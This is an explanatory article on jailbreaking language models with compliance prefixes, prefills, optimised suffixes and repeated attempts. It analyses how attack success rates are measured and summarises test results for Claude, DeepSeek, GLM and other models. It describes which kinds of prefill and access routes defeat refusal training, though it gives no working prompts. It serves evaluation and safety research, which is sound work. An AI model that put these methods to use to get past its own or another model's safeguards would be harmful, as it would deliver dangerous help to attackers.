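# Jailbreaking language models with compliance prefixes and repeated attempts

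## How language models learn to refuse, and how refusal is tested

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or writing malware. A jailbreak is an input or setting that someone uses to make a model comply with such a request. Many jailbreaks take skill to write or a lot of computing power to find, but two of the simplest take little of either. One makes the model's reply open with words of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". The other repeats the request, sometimes with small changes, until the model complies.

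### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one word at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

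A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. They stay fixed while the model writes, and only the text so far, including every word of the reply already written, changes from one step to the next.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random pick is. The model first computes a score u for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

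p(token) = exp(u / τ) / (sum of exp(u / τ) over all tokens),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the distribution stays as it is. Lower values favour the front-runner: in the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin show "all" rising from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 the four words are nearly level. "Temperature zero", or greedy decoding, means always taking the most probable token, so the same text should in principle always get the same continuation.

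Suppose that after some harmful request a model has only two possible first words, "Sorry" with probability 97% and "Sure" with 3%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over a far larger vocabulary.) If a hundred people send the identical request at τ = 1, about three of them will get a reply that starts with "Sure". The 3% shrinks to about 0.1% at τ = 0.5, grows to about 15% at τ = 2, and falls to zero under greedy decoding. These percentages are not quite the chance of compliance, because a reply can open with "Sure" and still turn into a refusal, but the rest of the reply depends on the first word.

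Real models waver like this on some requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters), running each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random picks. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests drew more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% across seeds at temperature zero, where one would expect none, and 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature zero to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to inconsistent labelling.

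Replies were inconsistent mostly on requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Higher temperatures made the replies more varied but not more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies there were less coherent. The toy example is too simple to capture this, since it predicts more compliance at higher temperatures.

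### How training produces refusals

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Because this stage trains the model only to continue text plausibly, it may well continue a harmful question by answering it. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

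Refusal comes mostly from the third stage, preference alignment, though developers can also include examples of it in the second stage. Each training example in preference alignment pairs a request with two candidate replies, one marked as better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply is a refusal stating that embezzlement is a felony, while the other reply starts to explain how to do it. Training makes replies like the preferred one more likely and replies like the other less likely.

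In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the replies of the model being trained. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A variant of RLHF called RLAIF takes its preferences from an AI system instead of from people. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that such methods can make models substantially safer when developers combine them with safety data and with manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

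All of this training adjusts probabilities, so it can make a compliant reply very unlikely without making it impossible. An experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that repeating a request is sometimes enough to get such a reply. The researchers took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, had refused every time in their ordinary test, and sent each one 100 times in its original wording at a common default temperature of 0.8. For half of the requests, the stricter of two judges counted at least one reply as harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which fits how the training works. They tested only one small, old model, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

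### Chat turns, and who controls them

A chat program wraps the user's message in other text before passing it to the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical layout. The text starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by a label for the user's turn and the user's message. It ends with a label that opens the assistant's turn, and the model's reply is the tokens it generates after that label. The user and assistant "turns" are therefore parts of one continuous text.

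The system prompt can also contain safety instructions. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes a line stating that Claude does not provide information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A refusal may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model's parameters.

An attacker's control over this layout depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and people reach it through a website or a programming interface. They usually control only their own message. The provider can also add filters, such as one program that screens incoming requests and another that screens replies. When a hosted model appears to refuse, it may have complied and a filter may have blocked its reply.

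An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download and run without the developer's controls. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) points out that whoever runs such a model can switch off the filters. They can also write the first words of the assistant's turn, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. Users of a hosted service can do this only if the provider's interface allows it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on training to prevent harmful answers, and an attacker can choose the point in the reply where the model takes over.

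### How a test of refusal works

A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests, a model with stated settings, a number of attempts per request, and a judge. An attempt is one generated reply to one request, whether or not the wording has changed since the last attempt. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a reply counts as compliance. Judges make mistakes, which can change the result a lot.

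Four request sets recur in this research. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) has about 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, discrimination and dangerous advice, plus a separate list of harmful strings for a different kind of test. HarmBench (2024) has 510 entries, 400 with text only and 110 with an image, on seven subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests in six categories, such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods, all with answers that a judge can check. ClearHarm (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) has 179 requests, all about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional or cyber weapons.

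The newer sets respond to faults in older ones. A language model wrote the AdvBench requests, and they are repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. Hollinsworth and colleagues object that many sets contain requests that closely resemble harmless ones. For example, one StrongREJECT request asks for a program that automates hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", it is an ordinary programming task, and the answer would still be useful to the original asker. A jailbreak that merely rephrases requests can therefore look powerful on such sets. The sets also differ in subject matter. A hundred of the HarmBench entries ask for copyrighted text, the subject on which Larsen's models were least consistent, so a rate on the whole of HarmBench and a rate on ClearHarm measure different things.

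*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the industry consortium MLCommons published in October 2026. The test used eight open-weight models and 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every request first as written and then in versions reworked with known jailbreaks. A group of judge models, calibrated against human labels, scored the replies. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones.

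MLCommons kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a preliminary screening, so the 11% figure doesn't measure how often these models fail on harmful requests in general. The consortium also left out models that are available only through a provider. With open-weight models it could keep its test material private, and the terms of hosted services may forbid this kind of testing. That choice was sensible, but the result doesn't show how the leading companies' hosted products, with their filters, would have done.

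### Compliance rate and attack success rate

Compliance here means giving the harmful help requested, rather than refusing or evading the request. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies under stated conditions. When those conditions include a jailbreak, researchers usually call this the attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the rate with one attempt per request, and ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

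Nguyen and colleagues stress that ASR@N is a share of requests, not of replies. Suppose a test makes ten attempts at each of ten requests, and ten of the hundred replies comply. If all ten compliant replies went to the same request, ASR@10 is 10%. If each request drew one, ASR@10 is 100%. A test with one attempt per request would on average give 10% in both cases. The cases differ in the per-attempt success probability, p, which is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. This probability can vary widely between requests to the same model, and an average hides the variation.

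ASR@N can be much higher than ASR@1. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, on 159 HarmBench requests. When they sent each request once in its plain form, one of the 159 succeeded (0.6%). When they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, with random changes to letters and capitals, 78% succeeded. Both the wording and the number of attempts changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

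Published figures also differ in what they count as a success. The standard HarmBench procedure uses greedy decoding and generates one reply per test prompt, so it doesn't measure whether repeated attempts would work. Struppek and colleagues' broadest measure is the share of requests for which at least one of 115 prefilled attempts worked, using five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill. For comparison, they also made 115 attempts per request without prefills. If they had made only one, the difference between the two figures would have combined the effect of the prefill with the effect of asking more often.

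## Compliance with and without an attack

A model's measured compliance can rise because someone attacks it or because someone asks it more often. Many published comparisons change both at once.

Imagine a model that complies with a plainly worded harmful request 2% of the time, and 50% of the time when the request comes with a certain attack. Suppose also that attempts are independent, so that one reply has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is the per-attempt success probability. Four tests of this one model would give four different compliance rates:

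| | One attempt per request | Five attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 10% |
| Attack | 50% | 97% |

Each column shows the effect of the attack at a fixed number of attempts, which is 48 percentage points with one attempt and 87 with five. Each row shows the effect of repetition, which is 8 points without the attack and 47 with it. Comparing only the 2% in one corner with the 97% in the opposite corner gives a rise of 95 points, but doesn't show how much is due to the attack and how much to repetition. Even with all four cells, the 95 points can't be divided uniquely between the two, because each adds more when combined with the other.

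### The effect of the attack as a formula

For a fixed number of attempts, the effect of an attack is

compliance rate under attack − compliance rate without the attack,

with the same requests and the same judge on both sides. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use this difference to measure prefills. They write it as P(comply | x, ŷ) − P(comply | x), where x is the request and ŷ is the text that the attacker has placed at the start of the reply, and they call it the Prefill Attack Rate.

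MLCommons calculates the same difference using safe replies instead of unsafe ones. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, defines a "Resilience Gap" as the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies to jailbroken ones. The result is the same because the safe and unsafe shares add up to 100%. For the October 2026 version of the benchmark, the gap is 7.57 points.

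The difference between the compliance rates with and without an attack doesn't show the starting level, so it is of little use without at least one of the two rates. It is near zero both for a model that refuses everything, attacked or not, and for one that complies with everything. If a model already complies with 90% of plain requests, the difference can't exceed 10 percentage points, however good the attack is. The difference can also be negative if the attack makes the model more suspicious or muddles its answers.

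### The UK test of May 2024

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced AI systems, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In May 2024 AISI published results for five language models already in public use, anonymized as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Most of the testing measured the models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, but AISI also tested how well all of them except Yellow refused harmful requests.

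The harmful questions came from the standard version of HarmBench, which is public, and from a private set that AISI wrote. AISI's questions asked specifically for harmful information that people are unlikely to need for harmless purposes, which avoids nearly innocent requests. Because the set was private, developers could not have trained their models on it.

AISI first asked the questions unchanged, then asked them again using one attack for each model. The attacks were fairly basic. Some put the question into a fixed template, and others followed a few steps to write a prompt for each question, which a handful of calls to another language model could automate. All went through the ordinary programming interface. AISI tuned each attack on a small group of questions and measured it on a different group, so the results aren't inflated by attacks that fit only the questions used to design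 them. But the results apply to an attacker willing to spend some time on trial and error with a particular model.

AISI's example of a simple attack is telling a model to start its response with words that suggest compliance, but it doesn't disclose the attacks it actually used. Its figures are therefore evidence about simple attacks in general, and outsiders can't tell how much of the effect, if any, came from such an instruction.

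An automated grader adapted from Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT grader judged compliance, and human experts also graded answers. AISI counted compliance in two ways, using either only the first answer to each question or the most compliant of five answers to the same question under the same attack.

AISI also tested whether the attacks made the answers worse, since a model that complies but gives nonsensical answers is less dangerous. It had no answer key for the harmful questions that it could report against, so it compared the models' accuracy with and without the attack on a separate, private set of harmless questions about similar subjects. Accuracy did not fall substantially. This makes it plausible that the harmful answers were correct too, but the evidence is indirect, because a model under attack could answer a harmless chemistry question correctly and still be vague or wrong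 on a harmful one.

With no attack, compliance was low for most of the models. The highest rate was 28%, for Green on the private questions, but Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reports that every model answered at least a few harmful questions. Under attack, all four models complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question in both sets. AISI's text doesn't give a percentage for "almost every". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gives 90% to 100%, while the Engadget article gives 98% to 100%.

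### What five attempts imply

A headline that compares 28% with nearly 100% may combine the effect of the attack with the effect of repeated attempts, because AISI's text doesn't specify whether the 28% refers to one attempt or five. Some arithmetic helps to separate the two effects.

Take 95% as a round figure for success within five attempts. If every question had the same per-attempt success probability p, and attempts were independent, then

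1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

Each single attempt would have to succeed about 45% of the time.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which raises the average success rate per attempt needed to reach 95% within five attempts. If the model answers a question every time, the four extra attempts add nothing. In the extreme case, the model always answers 95% of the questions and never answers the rest, so the success rate is 95% both per attempt and within five attempts. (The curve 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is a question's success rate per attempt, flattens as p grows, so by Jensen's inequality any spread in p lowers the five-attempt rate for a given average.) The true average therefore lies between 45% and 95%.

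Assuming independence seems reasonable here, because AISI repeated the same attack on the same question. The assumption would fail for an attacker who learned from each refusal and changed tactics. Even then, the average chance of success per attempt must be at least 95% / 5 = 19%, because the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances.

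A near-perfect success rate after thousands of attempts could come from a much lower success rate per attempt. The next table gives the lowest average per-attempt success rate that could produce a given final rate, assuming the attempts are independent. It includes a column for 10,000 attempts because Hughes and colleagues allowed up to that many per request in their best-of-N experiments.

| Requests with at least one success | Minimum average per attempt, 5 attempts | Minimum average per attempt, 10,000 attempts |
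|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 0.023% |
| 95% | 45% | 0.030% |
| 98% | 54% | 0.039% |

Success rates of 45% and 0.03% per attempt can both be summarized as "95% attack success". At 45%, someone typing by hand would succeed within two tries about 70% of the time. At 0.03%, they would need about 3,300 tries on average, and in practice would need software to make them.

The attack accounted for much of the increase in Green's compliance, whether the 28% was for one attempt or the best of five. If it was for one attempt, the attack raised average compliance per attempt from 28% to at least 45%, or to at least 37% if the final rate was only 90%. If it was the best of five, the average without an attack was between 6% and 28%, and the increase was probably larger. The other three models started lower, so the attacks must have raised their averages by more.

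It is harder to work out how much repetition alone would have raised Green's compliance rate. Assuming the 28% was for one attempt, five attempts without the attack would have brought Green to 81% if it had a 28% chance of answering each question on each attempt. The rate would have stayed at 28% if Green always answered the same questions and never answered the others. A single-attempt rate can't distinguish these cases, so a tester also has to run the repeated attempts without the attack.

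### Later government tests

AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

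CAISI's figures compare models under the same kind of attack. Its announcement gives no rate for plain requests, so we can't tell how much the jailbreak contributed to the 94%. US models may have become far more robust since AISI's 2024 results, but comparing those results with the 8% can't establish this because the tests differed. AISI tuned an attack to each model and counted the best of five answers, while CAISI used a technique already in common use, which developers have had a chance to train against.

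AISI's later findings are a reason for caution. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many kinds of malicious request) for every system they tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The report mostly measures defences by the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak, and doesn't give paired compliance rates like those from 2024.

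AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with the average success of attacks collected in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The fact that models have become more capable therefore does not give much reason to assume that the 2024 weaknesses have gone away. AISI thought that the effort a developer had put into safeguards mattered more.

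CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to a proper comparison of compliance with and without an attack. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a Chinese open-weight model and was probably the most capable one available at the time. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading defences. Because much security work has legitimate uses, it gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It recorded how often the model complied with the plain requests and how often it complied under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

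CAISI chose the best jailbreak for each model rather than for each request. If it had counted a request as a success whenever any of the 30 jailbreaks worked, the attacked rate in the two-by-two table would have included the effect of 30 attempts. Choosing the best of 30 can still slightly overstate the attack's success rate, because with only 30 requests one jailbreak may score highest by luck. In a separate test of hijacking attacks on AI agents, CAISI chose the attacks using one set of cases and measured them on another, but it describes no such split for the cyber requests.

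GLM-5.2 complied with few of the cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also measured the level of detail in each reply by how many of the keywords relevant to the request appeared in it. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the level of detail, so an attacker who used it would often have received a less useful answer than someone who asked directly. On a set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models, both with and without a jailbreak, and gave more detail.

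The US models had an advantage in this test because CAISI ran them with the filters their developers provide to the public, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. The comparison is realistic, because people who download GLM-5.2 would run it that way, but the difference can't be credited to the models' training alone. CAISI also notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter its parameters to remove the refusals. It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

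A low compliance rate under a fixed list of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI used three attack strategies on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model from 2026, and reports in *Security Stress Test* that they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tried. The attacks went through DeepSeek's official programming interface and needed no advanced expertise. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are different models, so their results don't contradict each other.

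The rate without an attack also depends heavily on how the tester words the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working exploits. GLM-5.2 never refused, over as many as 300 turns per task. These technical exercises have no stated criminal aim, and a security researcher might have good reasons to set them. But an attacker could want the same exploits and would not need a jailbreak to get them.

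AISI and CAISI found something similar later in 2026, when they jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without pushback. CAISI describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. On tasks like these, an attack would barely increase compliance for a model that offers no protection.

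## Opening a reply with words of agreement

Researchers often call instructions like the one in AISI's example prefix attacks, but the name also covers three other methods that work differently and need different access to the model. Most reports of near-perfect success concern the prefill, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply instead of asking the model for them.

### Four meanings of "prefix"

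An instructed prefix is a request, in the user's message, that the model begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is". Wei and colleagues described it in 2023 as "prefix injection". Anyone with a chat window can try it, but the model still generates the first words itself and may not follow the instruction.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) tested a prompt template that told models to open with a set agreeing sentence and follow several other rules about wording. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the template alone succeeded 100% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% with GPT-4 Turbo, and 0% with GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. Because the template included other rules, these results don't show the effect of the agreeing sentence by itself.

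A prefill fixes the model's first words, but it works only with open-weight models and with hosted services that accept it. In papers, it is also called a priming attack, an output-prefix attack or sockpuppetting.

An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of the user's message. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for such strings with a program that repeatedly changes the suffix to make a reply starting with something like "Sure, here is" more probable. The program uses gradients, which show how changes to the string would alter the model's probabilities, and calculating them requires the model's parameters. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only the probability of the reply's first token, which some hosted services reveal. With Llama 3 8B, adding a suffix to their template raised its success rate from 0% to 100%.

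Once someone has found a suffix, anyone can paste it into a chat window, and it sometimes works on other models. A suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues found using GPT-4 raised the template's success rate on Claude 3 Sonnet from 2% to 86% with one attempt per request. The same approach never worked on Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts. The researchers noticed that very long suffixes could produce the word "Sure" followed by an answer to an unrelated request, so an agreeing opening doesn't guarantee compliance.

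Some papers use "prefix" for text placed before the request in the user's message, rather than at the start of the reply. This text may be a story or a set of examples, and needn't mention how the reply should begin. Hughes and colleagues combined best-of-N jailbreaking with a prefix of this kind.

| Method | Where the attacker's text goes | Who writes the reply's first words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
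| Instructed prefix | User's message | The model | Ordinary chat |
| Prefill | Start of the assistant's turn | The attacker | A model the attacker runs, or an interface that accepts prefills |
| Optimised suffix | End of the user's message | The model | Parameters or token probabilities to find it, ordinary chat to use it |
| Text before the request | Start of the user's message | The model | Ordinary chat |

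### A prefill as a formula

Let x be the request together with the text around it, such as the system prompt and the labels that open each turn. Let y_1, y_2 and so on be the tokens of the reply. Normally the model draws each token from a distribution that depends on x and on the reply so far:

y_t ~ P(· | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where ~ means "drawn at random from". With a prefill, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the model starts at token k + 1:

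y_(k+1) ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k).

Struppek and colleagues define a prefill attack as one in which someone other than the model writes the first k tokens of its reply. The request and the model's parameters stay the same, and nothing in the text shows that the model didn't write those tokens.

The formula also shows how prefills relate to repeated attempts. Write ŷ for the whole opening. The chance of compliance without an attack is then

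P(comply | x) = P(ŷ | x) × P(comply | x, ŷ) + P(other opening | x) × P(comply | x, other opening).

The invented model from the first section opens with "Sure" 3% of the time. If 70% of those replies go on to comply, and no others do, the model complies 2.1% of the time without a prefill, and an attacker needs about 48 attempts on average to get one success. Prefilling "Sure" makes every reply open with it, which raises compliance to 70% and cuts the average to fewer than two attempts.

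Prefilling therefore has the same result as asking repeatedly and keeping only the replies that open with the chosen words, provided the model has some chance of writing those words itself. Prefilling one common word replaces a few dozen attempts. A particular fifteen-token sentence may be so unlikely that no practical number of attempts would produce it.

A prefill doesn't ensure success, because P(comply | x, ŷ) can still be low. This probability depends on both the model and the opening, and has to be measured experimentally.

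*J-Anchor* (2026), a paper about defending against prefills, distinguishes short fixed openings, such as an agreeing phrase, from "deep" ones that contain several sentences or part of an answer. With a long prefill, some of the harmful content may come from the attacker, so a fair test has to judge only what the model adds. Struppek and colleagues did this by hiding the prefills from their judges. Judging only the model's text also avoids counting the attacker's own "Sure, here is" as compliance.

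### The 100% results on Claude

Struppek and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that early open-weight models were vulnerable to simple prefills. Andriushchenko and colleagues applied the method to hosted models through Anthropic's API, which accepted prefills at the time. They reported 100% success on every Claude model they tried, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

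That figure combines three things: a prefill, the prompt template with its instructed prefix, and repeated attempts. The researchers call each new attempt a restart, and they drew the replies at temperature 1. GPT-4 was the judge, and a reply counted only if it scored 10 out of 10. Their detailed results make it possible to see how much each part contributed:

| Model | Template only, 1 attempt | Prefill only, 1 attempt | Prefill only, 10 attempts | Both, 1 attempt | Both, 10 attempts |
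|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 54% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 96% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a 100% success rate on the first attempt. Four of the others needed up to ten attempts per request, and Claude 2.1 needed up to 100. The figure for Claude 2.1 is the least reliable, since the researchers found that about 20% of the successes GPT-4 counted were false positives.

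The prefill alone never reached a 100% success rate within ten attempts, and how much it helped varied a lot between models. It added nothing to the template on the first attempt with Claude 2.0, but the template did not work without it on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each method alone succeeded on fewer than half of the requests, but together they succeeded on all of them.

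With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten attempts per request using the prefill alone raised the success rate from 36% to 66%. If every request had had the same 36% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have reached about 99%, so the prefill must have worked fairly often on some requests and rarely or never on others.

A perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%. The measured rate also depended on the judge. For Claude 3 Haiku, with the prefill alone and ten attempts, it was 32% when scored by a simple rule-based judge and 98% when scored by GPT-4. Still, the high rates on several models leave little doubt that prefills seriously weakened the refusals of leading models from 2023 and 2024.

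Other researchers then tried to improve prefills. According to Struppek and colleagues, Li and colleagues used a second language model to refine them in 2025. Most of these studies covered few models and few kinds of prefill, so they couldn't show whether words of agreement worked in general or whether success depended on choosing the right opening for a particular model.

### Fifty open-weight models

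The largest test so far, by Struppek and colleagues (ICML 2026), covered 50 open-weight models from six developers and used the 179 weapons-related requests in ClearHarm.

The researchers tested 23 kinds of prefill. Some simply agree to help, either in general terms or by naming the task. Others start the answer, give a supposed justification, or disguise the agreement with odd spelling or punctuation. For 20 of the kinds, a model without safety training wrote five variants for each request. For the other three, a program altered the text of existing prefills. This gave 115 prefills per request, or about 20,600 prefilled attempts per model.

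Two judge models evaluated each reply. One rated how helpful it was for the harmful purpose on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. A reply counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 with the first judge and passed the second, which makes the main results conservative.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The broad rate counts a request as a success if any of the 115 prefills worked. The narrow rate is based only on the kind of prefill that did best on the model being tested, and counts a request as a success if at least one of five variants of that kind worked.

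To match the narrow rate, the researchers split the 115 plain attempts at each request into 23 groups of five and took the group with the highest success rate. This slightly overstates what five plain attempts would normally achieve, because the best of 23 groups is partly lucky. The narrow rate for prefills has a similar bias, since the researchers chose the best kind of prefill after seeing the results.

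The results for six large, recent models were as follows. The researchers adapted their set-up for GPT-OSS.

| Model | Plain, best group of 5 | Best kind of prefill, 5 variants | Plain, any of 115 | Prefill, any of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
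| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32% | 0.6% | 75% |

(In their text, Struppek and colleagues place Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90% for the best single kind, but their detailed results give 87.2%.)

The comparison holds the number of attempts fixed, so it shows that the prefills themselves had a large effect. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful help at least once for only 9% of the requests when the researchers asked plainly 115 times, but for 92% when they used five variants of one kind of prefill. Asking more often without a prefill barely helped with four of the six models. With GLM-4.7, repeating a plain request added almost nothing after the first few attempts.

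For some older models, in contrast, repeated attempts alone accounted for most of the final compliance rate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied at least once with 93% of requests in 115 plain attempts and with 98% in 115 attempts with prefills, a difference of only five percentage points. The 50 models also include base models, which have had only pretraining. The Qwen3 base models complied with 92% to 98% of requests in 115 plain attempts, so prefills could raise the rate only slightly.

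The results extend beyond questions about weapons. When Struppek and colleagues repeated the test on StrongREJECT, which covers more subjects, the broad success rates for the same six models were between 80% and 97%. Without prefills, DeepSeek-R1 complied at least once with 83% of the ClearHarm requests but only 22% of those in StrongREJECT. The effect of the prefills on this model therefore looks much larger on StrongREJECT, even though the success rate with prefills is lower there.

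### Agreeing to help was usually not enough

Across the six models in the table, prefilling the reply with a generic agreeing phrase succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests, even though the attacker could try five variants. Phrases that agreed and also named the task averaged 47.1%, and the three most effective kinds of prefill averaged between 67% and 74%. These results don't support the popular explanation that a model will answer almost anything once its reply starts with "Sure".

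A generic phrase of agreement was hardly better than no prefill. For the same six models, the plain requests in the second column of the table succeeded about 16% of the time on average. The two averages aren't perfectly comparable, because the one for plain requests uses the group of five with the highest success rate for each model. Even so, a generic phrase alone can't explain success rates above 90%.

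Generic phrases succeeded on 19.6% of requests within five attempts. The average success rate for a single attempt must have been lower, unless all five variants worked on exactly the same requests. By the arithmetic of the previous section, it was between about 4% and 20%.

Putting the averages for the six models in order shows where the near-perfect figures come from:

| What counts as a success | Average over six models |
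|---|---|
| Any of 5 plain attempts (best group) | 16% |
| Any of 5 generic agreeing phrases | 20% |
| Any of 5 phrases that agree and name the task | 47% |
| Any of 5 variants of the best kind for each model | 79% |
| Any of 115 prefills of all kinds | 95% |

Most of the rise comes from using a more effective opening, and the rest comes from counting a request as a success if any of the 23 kinds works on it. But an attacker wouldn't know in advance which kind works best on a given model. One of the three strongest kinds succeeded on 96% of the requests with one model and on 12% with another. An attacker could run tests to find the best kind or simply try all 23, which is what the 95% measures.

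The variety of prefills probably mattered more than the number of attempts. For most of the six models, going from 5 to 115 plain attempts added little or nothing, but using all 23 kinds of prefill instead of one added 22 points for GLM-4.7 and 43 for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Struppek and colleagues didn't try 115 prefills of the same kind, so this remains uncertain.

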